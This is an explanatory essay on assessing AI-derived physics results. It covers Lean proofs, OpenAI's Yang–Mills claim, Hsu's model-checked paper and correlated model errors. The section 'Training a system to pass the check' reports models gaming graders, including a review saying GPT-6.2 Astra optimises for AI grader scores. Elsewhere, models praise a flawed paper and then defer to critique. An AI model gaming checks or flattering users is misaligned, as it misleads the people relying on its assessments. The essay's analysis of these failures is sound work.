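A pattern that holds for three, four, five and six gluons could still fail for seven. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), an internal version of GPT-5.2 worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The proof in the preprint uses the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds amplitudes for many gluons from smaller pieces and is equivalent to adding up all the diagrams. When gluon 1 decays into the others, only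 one term in the recursion is nonzero, and it can be rewritten as the formula.

Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* recounts that the physicists then spent a week analyzing the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. They confirmed that the formula solves the recursion. They also tested it against Steven Weinberg's soft theorem, which applies when the energy of one gluon falls to zero. The amplitude for n gluons must then become the amplitude for n − 1 gluons multiplied by ½[s(n−1,n) + s(n,1)]. If gluon n loses its energy, the formula clearly satisfies the theorem, because its last factor is exactly this expression. The formula also satisfies several identities that relate amplitudes with the gluons in different orders.

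There is good reason to be confident in the formula, although nobody has measured this amplitude and nobody could. The formula is a claim about what Yang–Mills theory, the accepted theory of gluons, implies under stated conditions. Specialists can read the proof, and a mistake would probably have shown up in the recursion or the soft theorem. Decades of experiments support the theory for ordinary momenta, although they don't test this consequence. If a better theory of the strong force replaced Yang–Mills theory, the formula would still be a theorem about the old one.

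### The same result for gravitons

A few weeks later, the same five authors extended the result to gravity by giving GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asking for the corresponding graviton amplitudes. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), the model solved the problem with the directed matrix-tree theorem, a result about counting branching networks, and drafted the paper. Much of the time between the two papers went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up, rather than finding the formula.

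*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) derives its simplest formula in two ways. One derivation assumes that an infinite-dimensional symmetry of gravity applies to these amplitudes, and that the amplitudes have no sudden jumps within a certain region. The other needs neither assumption, because it uses a recursion equivalent to adding up the Feynman diagrams. Since both derivations give the same formula, the assumptions evidently lead to the right answer in this case. If only the derivation from symmetry existed, a computer could verify every step, but readers would still have to decide whether to believe the assumptions.

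The graviton formula has a weaker connection to nature than the gluon formula, even if both proofs are equally good. Experiments have tested the theory of gluons in great detail, while nobody has detected a graviton. The calculation also contributes to the study of self-dual gravity, a simplified theory that Guevara and colleagues describe as a toy model for quantum gravity.

### Craig's grid for the Standard Model

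Nathaniel Craig's construction of the Standard Model on a grid also starts from an accepted theory, but more steps separate the proof from the physics. When physicists put a particle such as the electron on a grid in the obvious way, unwanted copies of it appear. The copies come in left-handed and right-handed versions and cancel out the difference between left and right that the weak force depends on.

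Martin Lüscher's 1998 solution for a simpler case allowed only fields that change very little around each small square of the grid. Craig keeps this restriction in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026). He fills in each field smoothly between the grid points, places the particles on finer and finer grids, and uses their behaviour near the limit to fix a rule for adding up their contributions. The Astra-led proof shows that this rule has the required symmetry.

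In *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, Witten (2026) credits Craig with overcoming the difficulties that had blocked this extension and describes another way to reach the same goal. He fills in the fields as Craig does but never puts the particles on the grid, so the unwanted copies never appear. Hsu published the same variant while Witten was writing. Their work makes it much more likely that such a definition is possible, though Craig's proof could still contain a mistake in its details.

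Craig calls his formulation one "of principle, rather than practice" and writes that defining the interacting continuum theory is still an open problem. He has a candidate theory on a grid, but has not proved that its predictions converge as the grid becomes infinitely fine. Witten says his own version could run on a computer in principle, but not with the Monte Carlo methods that physicists use for the strong force. These methods sample possible fields at random according to their probabilities, and in his version the numbers that would serve as probabilities are not always positive.

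The restriction on the fields also relies on a physical argument. Theorists expect the restriction to stop mattering on very fine grids, because forces like the strong force weaken at short distances. But one part of the electroweak force strengthens, so this argument does not cover the whole Standard Model. A reader can therefore be highly confident in the grid construction and much less confident in a complete mathematical definition of the Standard Model. Confidence in the model's tested predictions should hardly change, because that confidence came from experiments.

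### How Lean checks a proof

Few physicists will check all 123 pages of Craig's paper, and some AI proofs are far longer. Lean can check the individual steps instead. Someone first writes the theorem in Lean's language, which requires a precise definition of every object, and then writes the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. A person or an AI model can find the proof by any method, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

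Lean lets authors skip a step by writing "sorry", or add their own axioms, but it can also list everything a theorem depends on, so these shortcuts are easy to find. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explains in a report on ten mathematical results from OpenAI, the kernel either accepts a proof or rejects it, and nobody has to trust the model. Mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement expresses the original problem and judge whether the result matters, but this is much less work than reading the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that checking the translation means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

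Reading those statements requires care. In Lean, 1/2 = 0 is a correct theorem about whole numbers, because division of whole numbers discards the remainder. A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions, just as "every living dodo can swim" is true because there are no living dodos. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* documents an attempt to state some famous open problems formally. The attempted statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, was true only because nothing satisfied its conditions. The statement about Yang–Mills theory placed so few conditions on its fields and symmetries that it was not really about Yang–Mills theory.

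In July 2025 Jonathan Washburn, who described himself as outside academia, announced a Lean proof of the main open problem about Yang–Mills theory. *New Member* (Washburn, 2025) reports 9,250 lines of code with no skipped steps or added axioms, but Washburn had reduced the problem to a framework he had invented. Code that relies on such a framework can compile without proving anything about the theory physicists use.

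A Lean proof can also differ from the paper published with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team found this with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but the team's leader, Anders Hansen, thinks the code does reflect a solution.

Choosing a formal statement is harder in physics because quantum field theory has competing definitions. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) used Lean to verify that a field whose particles never interact satisfies one standard list of axioms in four dimensions. Woit objected in *Formalization of QFT?* that almost all the work went into fitting the field into one mathematical framework, which suits only a very simple kind of field. He thought the proof would have been too easy with a different standard definition.

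Physicists can also use Lean when they cannot prove their premises, as long as they list them. Reservoir's *seiberg-witten* describes a formal version of a well-known solution to a supersymmetric relative of Yang–Mills theory. Nobody has a rigorous proof of the solution, so the project states its physical inputs as eight named postulates, and Lean checks that the solution follows from them. A physicist who doubts the solution can then see which postulates to question.

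### OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the existence of several quantum field theories in four dimensions. These included quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and gluons, and what the company called a "unified completion of the Standard Model". As part of this work, OpenAI claimed a proof of the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which has gluon-like particles but no matter. It said it had finished a Lean version of this proof.

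To prove that such a theory exists, mathematicians usually start with a version of it on a grid, then show that its predictions approach those of a consistent theory as the spacing shrinks to zero and the grid grows without limit. Proving that Yang–Mills theory exists is half of a Millennium Prize problem set by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The other half, which OpenAI's proof does not address, is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

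Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI published its new mathematical results immediately but left the release of the physics material to an outside group. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong force, chairs this group of five physicists. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

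Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a week later they declared themselves satisfied with the result for pure Yang–Mills theory and released about a million lines of Lean. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. It builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and Witten told the reporter that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s.

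In a later statement with the same title, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that the hard question was whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. For example, a construction could satisfy general axioms for quantum field theory and still describe particles that never interact. Lean could not have revealed this weakness, because the weaker theorem was valid. The group wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The group also found that the submission does not properly credit the earlier work it depends on.

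Woit denies that the result settles even the existence half of the prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official description of the problem, by Witten and Arthur Jaffe, who is also a member of Gross's group. The description excludes existence proofs based only on compactness, unless other methods establish properties of the limit, such as a mass gap. A compactness argument shows that some limit exists without identifying it. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on never approaches a single value, but because it is bounded, some selection of its terms must. Taking every other term gives a limit of 1 or −1, depending on the starting term. A series of finer grids might similarly lead to more than one theory.

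Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper accompanying the proof acknowledges this gap, since it does not prove that the infinite-volume limit is unique. Woit therefore has a serious argument that OpenAI overstated its progress on the prize problem. In making this argument, he identifies no invalid step in the proof, which Witten called a "very important milestone". The Clay Institute has to judge whether the proof establishes enough other properties of the limit.

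Physicists have little reason to trust Yang–Mills theory more than before, because experiments had already confirmed its predictions. A theory may not need to exist in this strict sense to be useful. Many theorists suspect that quantum electrodynamics, taken on its own, doesn't exist in this sense, yet its predictions are extremely accurate. If someone proved that it breaks down at extremely high energies, physicists would go on using it at lower ones, as they did with Fermi's theory of beta decay.

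### QCD and the SU(5) construction

The claims about QCD and the Standard Model have had much less scrutiny. On 25 November Gross's group released all its remaining material from OpenAI. The group marked each item as unassessed, listed the problems it already knew of, and said that the release was not an endorsement. After a quick look, Woit described the notes on these two parts as highly incomplete. He found nothing in the QCD material about the physics people would want to derive from it, such as light pions or the confinement of quarks inside protons and neutrons. Proving that some theory with quarks and gluons exists would be a considerable achievement, but it would not explain why protons exist.

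The "completion of the Standard Model" is a theory with the SU(5) symmetry that Georgi and Glashow used in 1974. One mathematical reason to choose it is that the matter particles of the Standard Model fit neatly into SU(5), which Witten uses to show that their symmetries survive quantisation. Another is that a single SU(5) force becomes weaker at short distances, which avoids the difficulty with the part of the electroweak force that becomes stronger.

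Woit's main objection is that OpenAI's construction has no Higgs field. In Georgi and Glashow's theory, one set of Higgs fields splits the single SU(5) force into the strong and electroweak forces, and another gives mass to the W and Z particles. Without these fields, something else would have to break the symmetry, and Woit found no account of how this happens. Unless something in the construction does break it, the construction does not describe a world with separate strong, weak and electromagnetic forces, and "completion of the Standard Model" is the wrong name for it. Woit also called OpenAI's description fraudulent, but the missing field does not show that anyone intended to deceive.

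Adding the Higgs fields would make the name more accurate without making the theory true. Experiments ruled out the simplest version of SU(5) in 1983 because it predicts that protons decay faster than the measurements allow. A flawless proof that this theory exists would show only that nature could consistently have worked that way.

Physicists don't agree on what to try to prove about quantum gravity. Vishnu Jejjala, a theoretical physicist at Wits University in Johannesburg quoted by Head Topics, says that the Yang–Mills result shows what language models can do when the target is fixed and the criteria are written down. He considers choosing the right physical principles a fundamentally different task. A Lean proof that some theory satisfies all of Chandrasekaran's axioms would answer Oppenheim's main objection to his preprint. But the proof would give someone who already thought the axioms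 had a 5% chance of describing nature, assuming they were consistent, no reason to raise that figure.

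## Independent checks by people and by other AI systems

Lean cannot check whether a theory's axioms are plausible or whether a calculation answers the right question, so people or other AI systems have to. Agreement among several of them is more reassuring if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. A check is independent if it does not share its errors with the process that produced the theory or with the other checks.

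In the earlier example, a consistency check cut 10,000 candidate theories to 210, of which 10 were right. Suppose a second check also passes every right theory and 2% of wrong ones. If its errors are independent of the first check's, only about 4 of the 200 wrong theories pass, leaving about 14 theories, of which about 71% are right. If the second check errs on exactly the same theories as the first, all 210 pass again and the second check adds no information.

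Most real pairs of checks probably fall in between. In the table, some of the 200 wrong theories pass both checks for the same reason, such as a mistake in a textbook that both checks rely on. The second check catches 98% of the others.

| Wrong theories that fool both checks for a shared reason | Survivors of the second check | Share of survivors that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 71% |
| 10 | 24 | 42% |
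| 20 | 34 | 30% |
| 100 | 112 | 9% |
| 200 | 210 | 5% |

A weakness that affects only a tenth of the wrong theories is enough to lower the share of passing theories that are right from 71% to 30%. Adding more checks with the same weakness barely helps. If the same 20 wrong theories pass every check, 30 theories would remain even after a hundred checks, and only a third of them would be right.

People share errors too, as Infeld did when he produced his own proof of Einstein's mistaken claim that gravitational waves do not exist.

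### How often models make the same mistakes

Different language models can make the same mistake for several reasons. Their developers train them on much of the same text, so they can all learn a common textbook mistake. For example, physicists often assumed that single-minus gluon amplitudes vanish. Models that had learned this could all have approved a derivation that relied on the assumption in a case where it fails. Developers also use similar designs and training methods. Giving several models the same prompt can also lead them all to overlook the same problem. If the prompt asks whether each step follows from the last, they may all fail to check whether the whole calculation is relevant.

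*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one set of 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would have produced 33%. Among 349 models on another set, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. After allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. More accurate models also had more errors in common.

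Part of this last effect could come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake. Some wrong options are also easy to mistake for the right answer, for people as well as models.

Shared errors limit what a vote among models can achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted.

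Forecasts show a similar pattern. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. Some of the correlation would exist even without a shared misconception, because an event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction.

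Given these studies, it is unreasonable to count agreement among several models as several independent checks unless someone has tested the models together. The studies do not provide a number for the table above. That would take a different experiment, one measuring how often a second model approves a wrong physical theory that a first model has approved.

### Hsu's paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics

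Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, checked a paper with several AI models before a journal accepted it, but the paper still contained a basic flaw. Oppenheim used this paper as his example of science slop.

In quantum mechanics, an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how a system's state changes. The theory is linear because the Hamiltonian does not depend on the state. In 1989 Steven Weinberg proposed a nonlinear version, in which the Hamiltonian does depend on the state. Within two years Nicolas Gisin and Joe Polchinski showed that such theories would allow signals to travel faster than light. David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran later proposed a nonlinear model meant to avoid this problem.

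Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, looked for a general test of whether such theories are compatible with relativity. Relativity allows physicists to slice spacetime into successive moments in many different ways, and the choice must not affect any prediction. In a formalism due to Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger, a physicist can push a slice slightly forward at a point x and then at a distant point y, or do the same in the opposite order. Both orders have to lead to the same state, which requires

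[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_y N(x) − δ_x N(y)) = 0

Here H is the ordinary Hamiltonian at a point and N is the added nonlinear term. The square brackets mean the difference between applying two operators in one order and in the reverse order, and δ_y N(x) is the change in N at x when the slice moves forward at y.

Hsu applied this test to three kinds of nonlinear term. Two failed, including Kaplan and Rajendran's. The third was a local term like Weinberg's, which depends only on the average value of a quantity at the same point. It passed under the usual assumption that operators at distant points can be applied in either order. But Hsu argued that this assumption cannot hold in nonlinear theories, and that the local term therefore fails too.

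In a companion article, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu says that the main idea came from GPT-5. He was testing several models on a 2014 paper of his when GPT-5 suggested using the Tomonaga–Schwinger formalism and wrote down the central equations. He then used separate copies of models to generate and verify each step. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max did most of the work, and The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports that he added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds of verification. The five models came from five companies. Hsu argues that this procedure sharply reduces errors, but warns that non-experts who use AI this way will produce large amounts of "subtly incorrect output".

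Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, showed that the test detects whether a theory's Hamiltonian is local, not whether the theory is linear. An ordinary linear theory also fails the test if its Hamiltonian multiplies quantities at two distant points.

The test also leaves out entanglement, which Gisin and Polchinski had identified as the source of the trouble. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two particles whose spins are always opposite, and Bob's Hamiltonian contains a term proportional to the average spin of his particle. Before Alice measures hers, Bob's average is zero, so the term is also zero. If she finds her spin pointing up, his average becomes −1 and the term immediately becomes nonzero, however far away he is.

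Hsu replied in the comments on Oppenheim's blog, superposer, that Kaplan and Rajendran's model fails the new conditions, and suggested that these may be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. Physicists still propose nonlinear theories, he wrote, so the question deserves a closer look within quantum field theory. This is a fair answer to Oppenheim's first complaint, that physicists had known the answer for 35 years, but it does not address the objection that a linear theory can fail the test for the same reason.

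In *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, Diósi (2026) then redid the derivation. He let the fields evolve linearly and applied the nonlinear term only to the state, as is standard. Operators at distant points can then still be applied in either order, and the local term passes the test without any extra assumption. Hsu had supported the opposite conclusion with his 2014 paper, but Diósi points out that that paper's nonlinear term was nonlocal.

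Oppenheim and Diósi agree that Hsu's case against the local term fails, but they disagree about whether the local theory is compatible with relativity. Oppenheim thinks it violates relativity and so ought to fail a good test. Diósi thinks its equation is fully compatible with relativity and that faster-than-light signals appear only when someone measures an entangled system. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026), which develops a nonlinear theory of gravity, supports Diósi's view that the difficulty lies in measurement. In that theory, influences travel no faster than light between measurements, but faster-than-light signalling becomes possible if a measurement changes the state everywhere at once.

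### What each check missed

The verifying models checked the derivation step by step, but the most serious flaw was in the choice of test. They may also have shared a gap in their knowledge of the literature, since none of them raised a result that Kajuri cites. In the late 1990s, Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that the Tomonaga–Schwinger approach breaks down for arbitrary slices in spacetimes with more than two dimensions. If their result applies here, the paper's starting point is not well defined. Kajuri says Hsu's method relies on the rule of thumb that an idea is probably good if the models converge on it, but in this case they converged on a flawed one.

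Hsu was an expert on the subject and took responsibility for the whole paper, but he accepted the test and misapplied his own earlier result. The journal's review improved the paper. *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, the notes to an episode of Hsu's podcast Manifold, calls the Kaplan–Rajendran model a "referee-driven" test case. That model is both nonlocal and nonlinear, so adding it could have exposed the problem, but evidently nobody then tried a theory that was nonlocal and linear.

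The published paper says that Hsu used AI models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". A referee who read only this would not have known that the central idea came from GPT-5, and might reasonably have assumed that an experienced physicist had chosen the test for good reasons. One commenter on *Theoretical Physics Slop* criticised this omission. Another said that a large publisher had used AI to generate a referee report on his work. If that becomes common, peer review may miss the same errors as the models that help write the papers.

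Oppenheim also missed the flaw at first. He wrote in the original version of his post that he had no reason to doubt the mathematics, and added the more serious objection on 7 December 2025. He also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper. GPT-5.1 pointed out that the paper contributed nothing new, while Gemini praised it as a breakthrough until he mentioned the earlier work. All three identified the main flaw only after he had pointed it out. GPT-5.1 then described his challenge as "exactly the right one", but its agreement is weak evidence because it had missed the problem itself.

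One failure cannot show how often such checks fail, and this paper attracted attention partly because it went wrong.

### AI systems as judges of hypotheses

A much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested AI judges on thousands of hypotheses. The team invited the researchers behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to take part. For each paper, a model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background, and 26 AI systems proposed hypotheses without seeing the researchers' own. Each researcher then rated five of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. In total, 6,749 scientists provided 25,139 sets of ratings.

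The models rarely proposed null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect, difference or relationship. Scientists do not propose them often, but every model did so even less. This finding is about generating ideas, not about how often a model rejects a wrong theory. It still matters for checking, because the best alternative to a proposed cause is often that there is no effect to explain.

Bao and colleagues also asked three AI systems to rate the same hypotheses on the scale the scientists had used. No system's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality, and a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The AI ratings mostly clustered a little above the middle of the scale, and telling the systems to use extreme scores barely changed this.

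A reviewer who approves nearly everything gives readers almost no information. Suppose an AI reviewer approves 90% of right theories and 80% of wrong ones. It would approve 9 right theories and 160 wrong ones from the 210 survivors, so the share of right theories would rise only from 4.8% among the survivors to 5.3% among those approved.

Scientists are not a perfect standard either. Bao and colleagues found that two human reviewers of conference submissions agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Authors in the main study also rated hypotheses as more probable when they resembled their own. An AI judge could therefore disagree with scientists and be right. The main study measures agreement with expert opinion, and only experiments could show which hypotheses are true.

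Agreement improved when Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings. Given two biology hypotheses, the model correctly predicted which one an author would consider more probable 67% of the time. The best general-purpose judge they report on this measure was right 55% of the time across all fields.

Kim and colleagues used AI models to judge other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. This overrating was often stronger when both models came from the same company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, so a laboratory that uses an older model to check a newer one might reject some of its best work.

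### Training a system to pass the check

A check also becomes less informative once a system has learned to pass it. Suppose developers train the system that produced the 10,000 candidates by rewarding it for each theory that passes the 2% check, until everything it produces passes. If training favours all passing theories equally, right or wrong, the output will contain the same mixture as the 210 survivors. About 476 of the next 10,000 theories will then be right, instead of 10, but the check won't distinguish them from the wrong ones because all 10,000 will pass.

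This is a large improvement in the system, but every theory now passes the check, so passing is no longer evidence about an individual theory, and the check's likelihood ratio has fallen from 50 to 1. A reader who knows that 4.8% of the output is right and still applies the old ratio of 50 will count the check twice and estimate a 71% chance that a given theory is right.

Training can also make things worse, because it might be easier for a system to learn which errors the check misses than to find correct theories, which are rare and hard to construct. If training makes the ratio of wrong to correct theories among those that pass ten times higher, only 0.5% of the output will be correct.

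This problem could affect the model that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings. Because scientists favour hypotheses that resemble their own, a system that learned to get high scores from that model would probably drift towards what scientists already believe. Its scores would rise whether or not its hypotheses became more accurate.

Hsu's method of revising until the models agreed creates a mild version of the same pressure, even though nobody trained a model on the result. Each round removes only the mistakes that the verifiers can detect. There is also anecdotal evidence from newer systems. In a November 2026 review of GPT-6.2 Astra, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

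The obvious remedy is to keep at least one good check out of training and revision. Suppose a fresh check, with independent errors, passed every right theory and 2% of wrong ones. Of the 10,000 theories from the first trained system, it would pass all 476 right ones and about 190 wrong ones, so 71% of the theories that passed would be right. But developers can make this check unreliable too if they revise the system each time they see the results.

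### Four ways to check a theory

Methods for checking a theory differ mainly in what the checker starts with. Someone who rederives a result from scratch starts with the assumptions and the question, without looking at the original derivation or answer. This is good at finding algebraic mistakes, hidden assumptions and conclusions that do not follow, but it is much less likely to reveal that the assumptions are false or that the question is the wrong one to ask. Diósi's comment comes close to a rederivation, although he had read Hsu's argument first.

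Rederiving a result with AI is a weaker check if the model has already seen another model's answer. When Schwartz supervised Claude's calculation, his rules allowed him to paste in calculations by GPT or Gemini. This can help expose a discrepancy, but later agreement between the models is not independent.

In adversarial review, a critic tries to break the result, for example by looking for a counterexample. Oppenheim found one when he applied Hsu's test to a linear theory. This method can reveal that a question was badly chosen, which rederiving the result would not show, however often it was repeated. But how well the method works depends heavily on the critic.

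Current models may be better at finding errors than the ones Oppenheim used. Researchers could test this by planting errors in sound papers and counting how many a model finds and how many false objections it raises. The false objections matter because models can be too ready to accept criticism. Oppenheim describes a *Nature* paper in which he and his colleagues had found mistakes. Models praised the paper and could not find the mistakes even when he told them there were at least two. Once he gave them the critique, they agreed that the paper was fatally flawed. Neither their praise nor their later agreement was good evidence about the paper.

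A rival group can try to reproduce a result with its own methods and assumptions. It is more likely to question choices that the original group takes for granted, and it has no reason to be lenient. It may also give up too early if it wants the theory to fail, so outsiders need to see where the attempt failed. Both groups can still share errors common to their field, as well as errors from any AI model they both use.

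In a structured debate, two sides argue for and against a claim in front of a judge. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The judge does not need to check the entire theory, because each side has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's argument. Debate fails if both sides make the same error, or if the judge cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one.

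Hsu and Kajuri had an informal debate of this kind below Kajuri's post. Hsu replied that Torre and Varadarajan's result rules out only the evolution between widely separated slices, whereas his test concerns very small changes to a slice. This narrowed the dispute from a whole formalism to one technical question, which Kajuri put to Varadarajan. Varadarajan answered that even the small changes are ill-defined. Kajuri still thought it plausible that a version of the test could work in a theory that leaves out the shortest wavelengths.

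## The track record of the system that produced the theory

Most people cannot settle a dispute like the one between Hsu and Kajuri themselves, but they can ask how often the system that produced a theory has been right before. If nine of its last ten theories passed their tests, the next one will probably pass too. Dawid's meta-inductive argument has the same form but relies on the record of a whole research tradition rather than a single system.

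A system's track record is the complete list of its past claims and their outcomes. People with no stake in the system should judge those outcomes. The past claims also have to resemble the new theory, because a system that calculates well may still be bad at choosing assumptions. The published records of AI systems in science usually don't meet at least one of these requirements.

### From past successes to a probability

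In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of prediction. If s of a system's n past claims were right, the probability that the next one is right is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If nine of a system's ten tested claims succeeded, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next claim a 10/12, or 83%, chance of success. This is below the raw rate of 90% because the rule initially treats every success rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, and ten results only partly shift that starting assumption. The rule also assumes that the next claim comes from the same process as the earlier ones.

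Laplace's rule starts with too high an estimate for fundamental theories. It gives 1/2 for a system with no record, and hardly any physicist would give a new theory of quantum gravity even odds. A reader can correct for this by replacing the one success and one failure that the rule adds to the record with other imaginary cases. Someone who firmly expects one such theory in a hundred to be right could add 1 success and 99 failures, and nine real successes in ten would then raise the estimate from 1% to 9%. Someone who held the same expectation less firmly could add 0.1 successes and 9.9 failures, and the same record would raise the estimate to 45.5%.

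Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If a system has had no failures in n trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a system that fails that often has about a 5% chance of getting through n trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 successes in a row, the failure rate could be 10%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. No AI system has yet produced a confirmed theory in fundamental physics.

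These formulas give badly wrong answers if people see mainly the successes. Suppose a system makes 100 claims, of which 10 are right, and its developer announces nine successes and one failure. A reader who knows only those ten gets 83% from Laplace's rule, while the full list gives 11/102, or 11%. Developers could prevent this by registering every claim before anyone tests it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

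A system's track record is hard to put together from news reports. One example is the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that writes complete machine-learning papers. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) mentions that one of its manuscripts scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Sakana had submitted three. The article also cites an independent evaluation in which 42% of the system's experiments failed because of coding errors, but that evaluation tested an earlier version, so its failure rate and the workshop result don't belong in the same record.

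### Predicted and synthesised materials

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its materials science system, GNoME, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, and that it expected about 380,000 of them to be stable. A compound is stable here if, according to a quantum-mechanical calculation, it cannot lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

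The 736 structures that had been made are only about 0.2% of those GNoME predicted to be stable, but that isn't its success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. The 736 also don't show that the rest are right, since chemists choose compounds they expect to be able to make. A laboratory could estimate the success rate by trying to make 50 randomly chosen structures and reporting every result.

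Some chemists also doubted that GNoME's predictions were discoveries. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises a critique by Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who found little evidence that the predicted compounds were novel, credible and useful all at once. Thousands of them, for instance, contain scarce radioactive elements such as promethium.

On the day of the GNoME announcement, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that it had automated the next step, synthesis. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) described the A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders while software plans the recipes and interprets the results. The original abstract, which the research index QxMD reproduces, reported that the lab made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

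The A-Lab identified its products by powder diffraction. X-rays scatter off a powder in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software compares this pattern with the one expected for the target. A group of chemists including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London reviewed the data and concluded that the automated analysis was unreliable and that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They also pointed out that each element had its own positions in the predicted crystals, whereas in real materials different elements often share positions at random. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew.

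The A-Lab team published an *Author Correction* in 2026 that acknowledged concerns about the compounds' identification and novelty. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* reports that the correction upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. The amended paper gives a success rate of 63%, or 36 compounds from 57 targets. It now claims only that the materials were new to the platform that made the predictions, and its title no longer calls them novel.

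The A-Lab's success rate at making its target materials fell only slightly, from 71% to 63%. Schoop and Palgrave's group would put its success rate at discovering new materials at zero. The A-Lab's own software made the initial assessment, and outsiders' objections took more than two years to change the published record.

Since then, predictions have moved much further ahead of synthesis. Proposed crystals outnumber the compounds anyone has made by more than ten to one, according to *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025). Calculated stability does not narrow the list enough. One database contains 21 structures of silicon dioxide within 0.01 electronvolts of the stability limit, and chemists cannot determine from the calculation which of them will form in a furnace. The novelty of predicted compounds is also still in question. A paper by Juelsholt, cited in *Experimental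 Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), found that MatterGen, Microsoft's generator of crystal structures, predicts compounds from its own training data.

### Hypotheses in biology

A hypothesis about a mechanism is more like a theory than a predicted crystal is, but the track records for such hypotheses are much shorter. One well-known case involves Google's AI co-scientist, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes as a group of agents that generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses.

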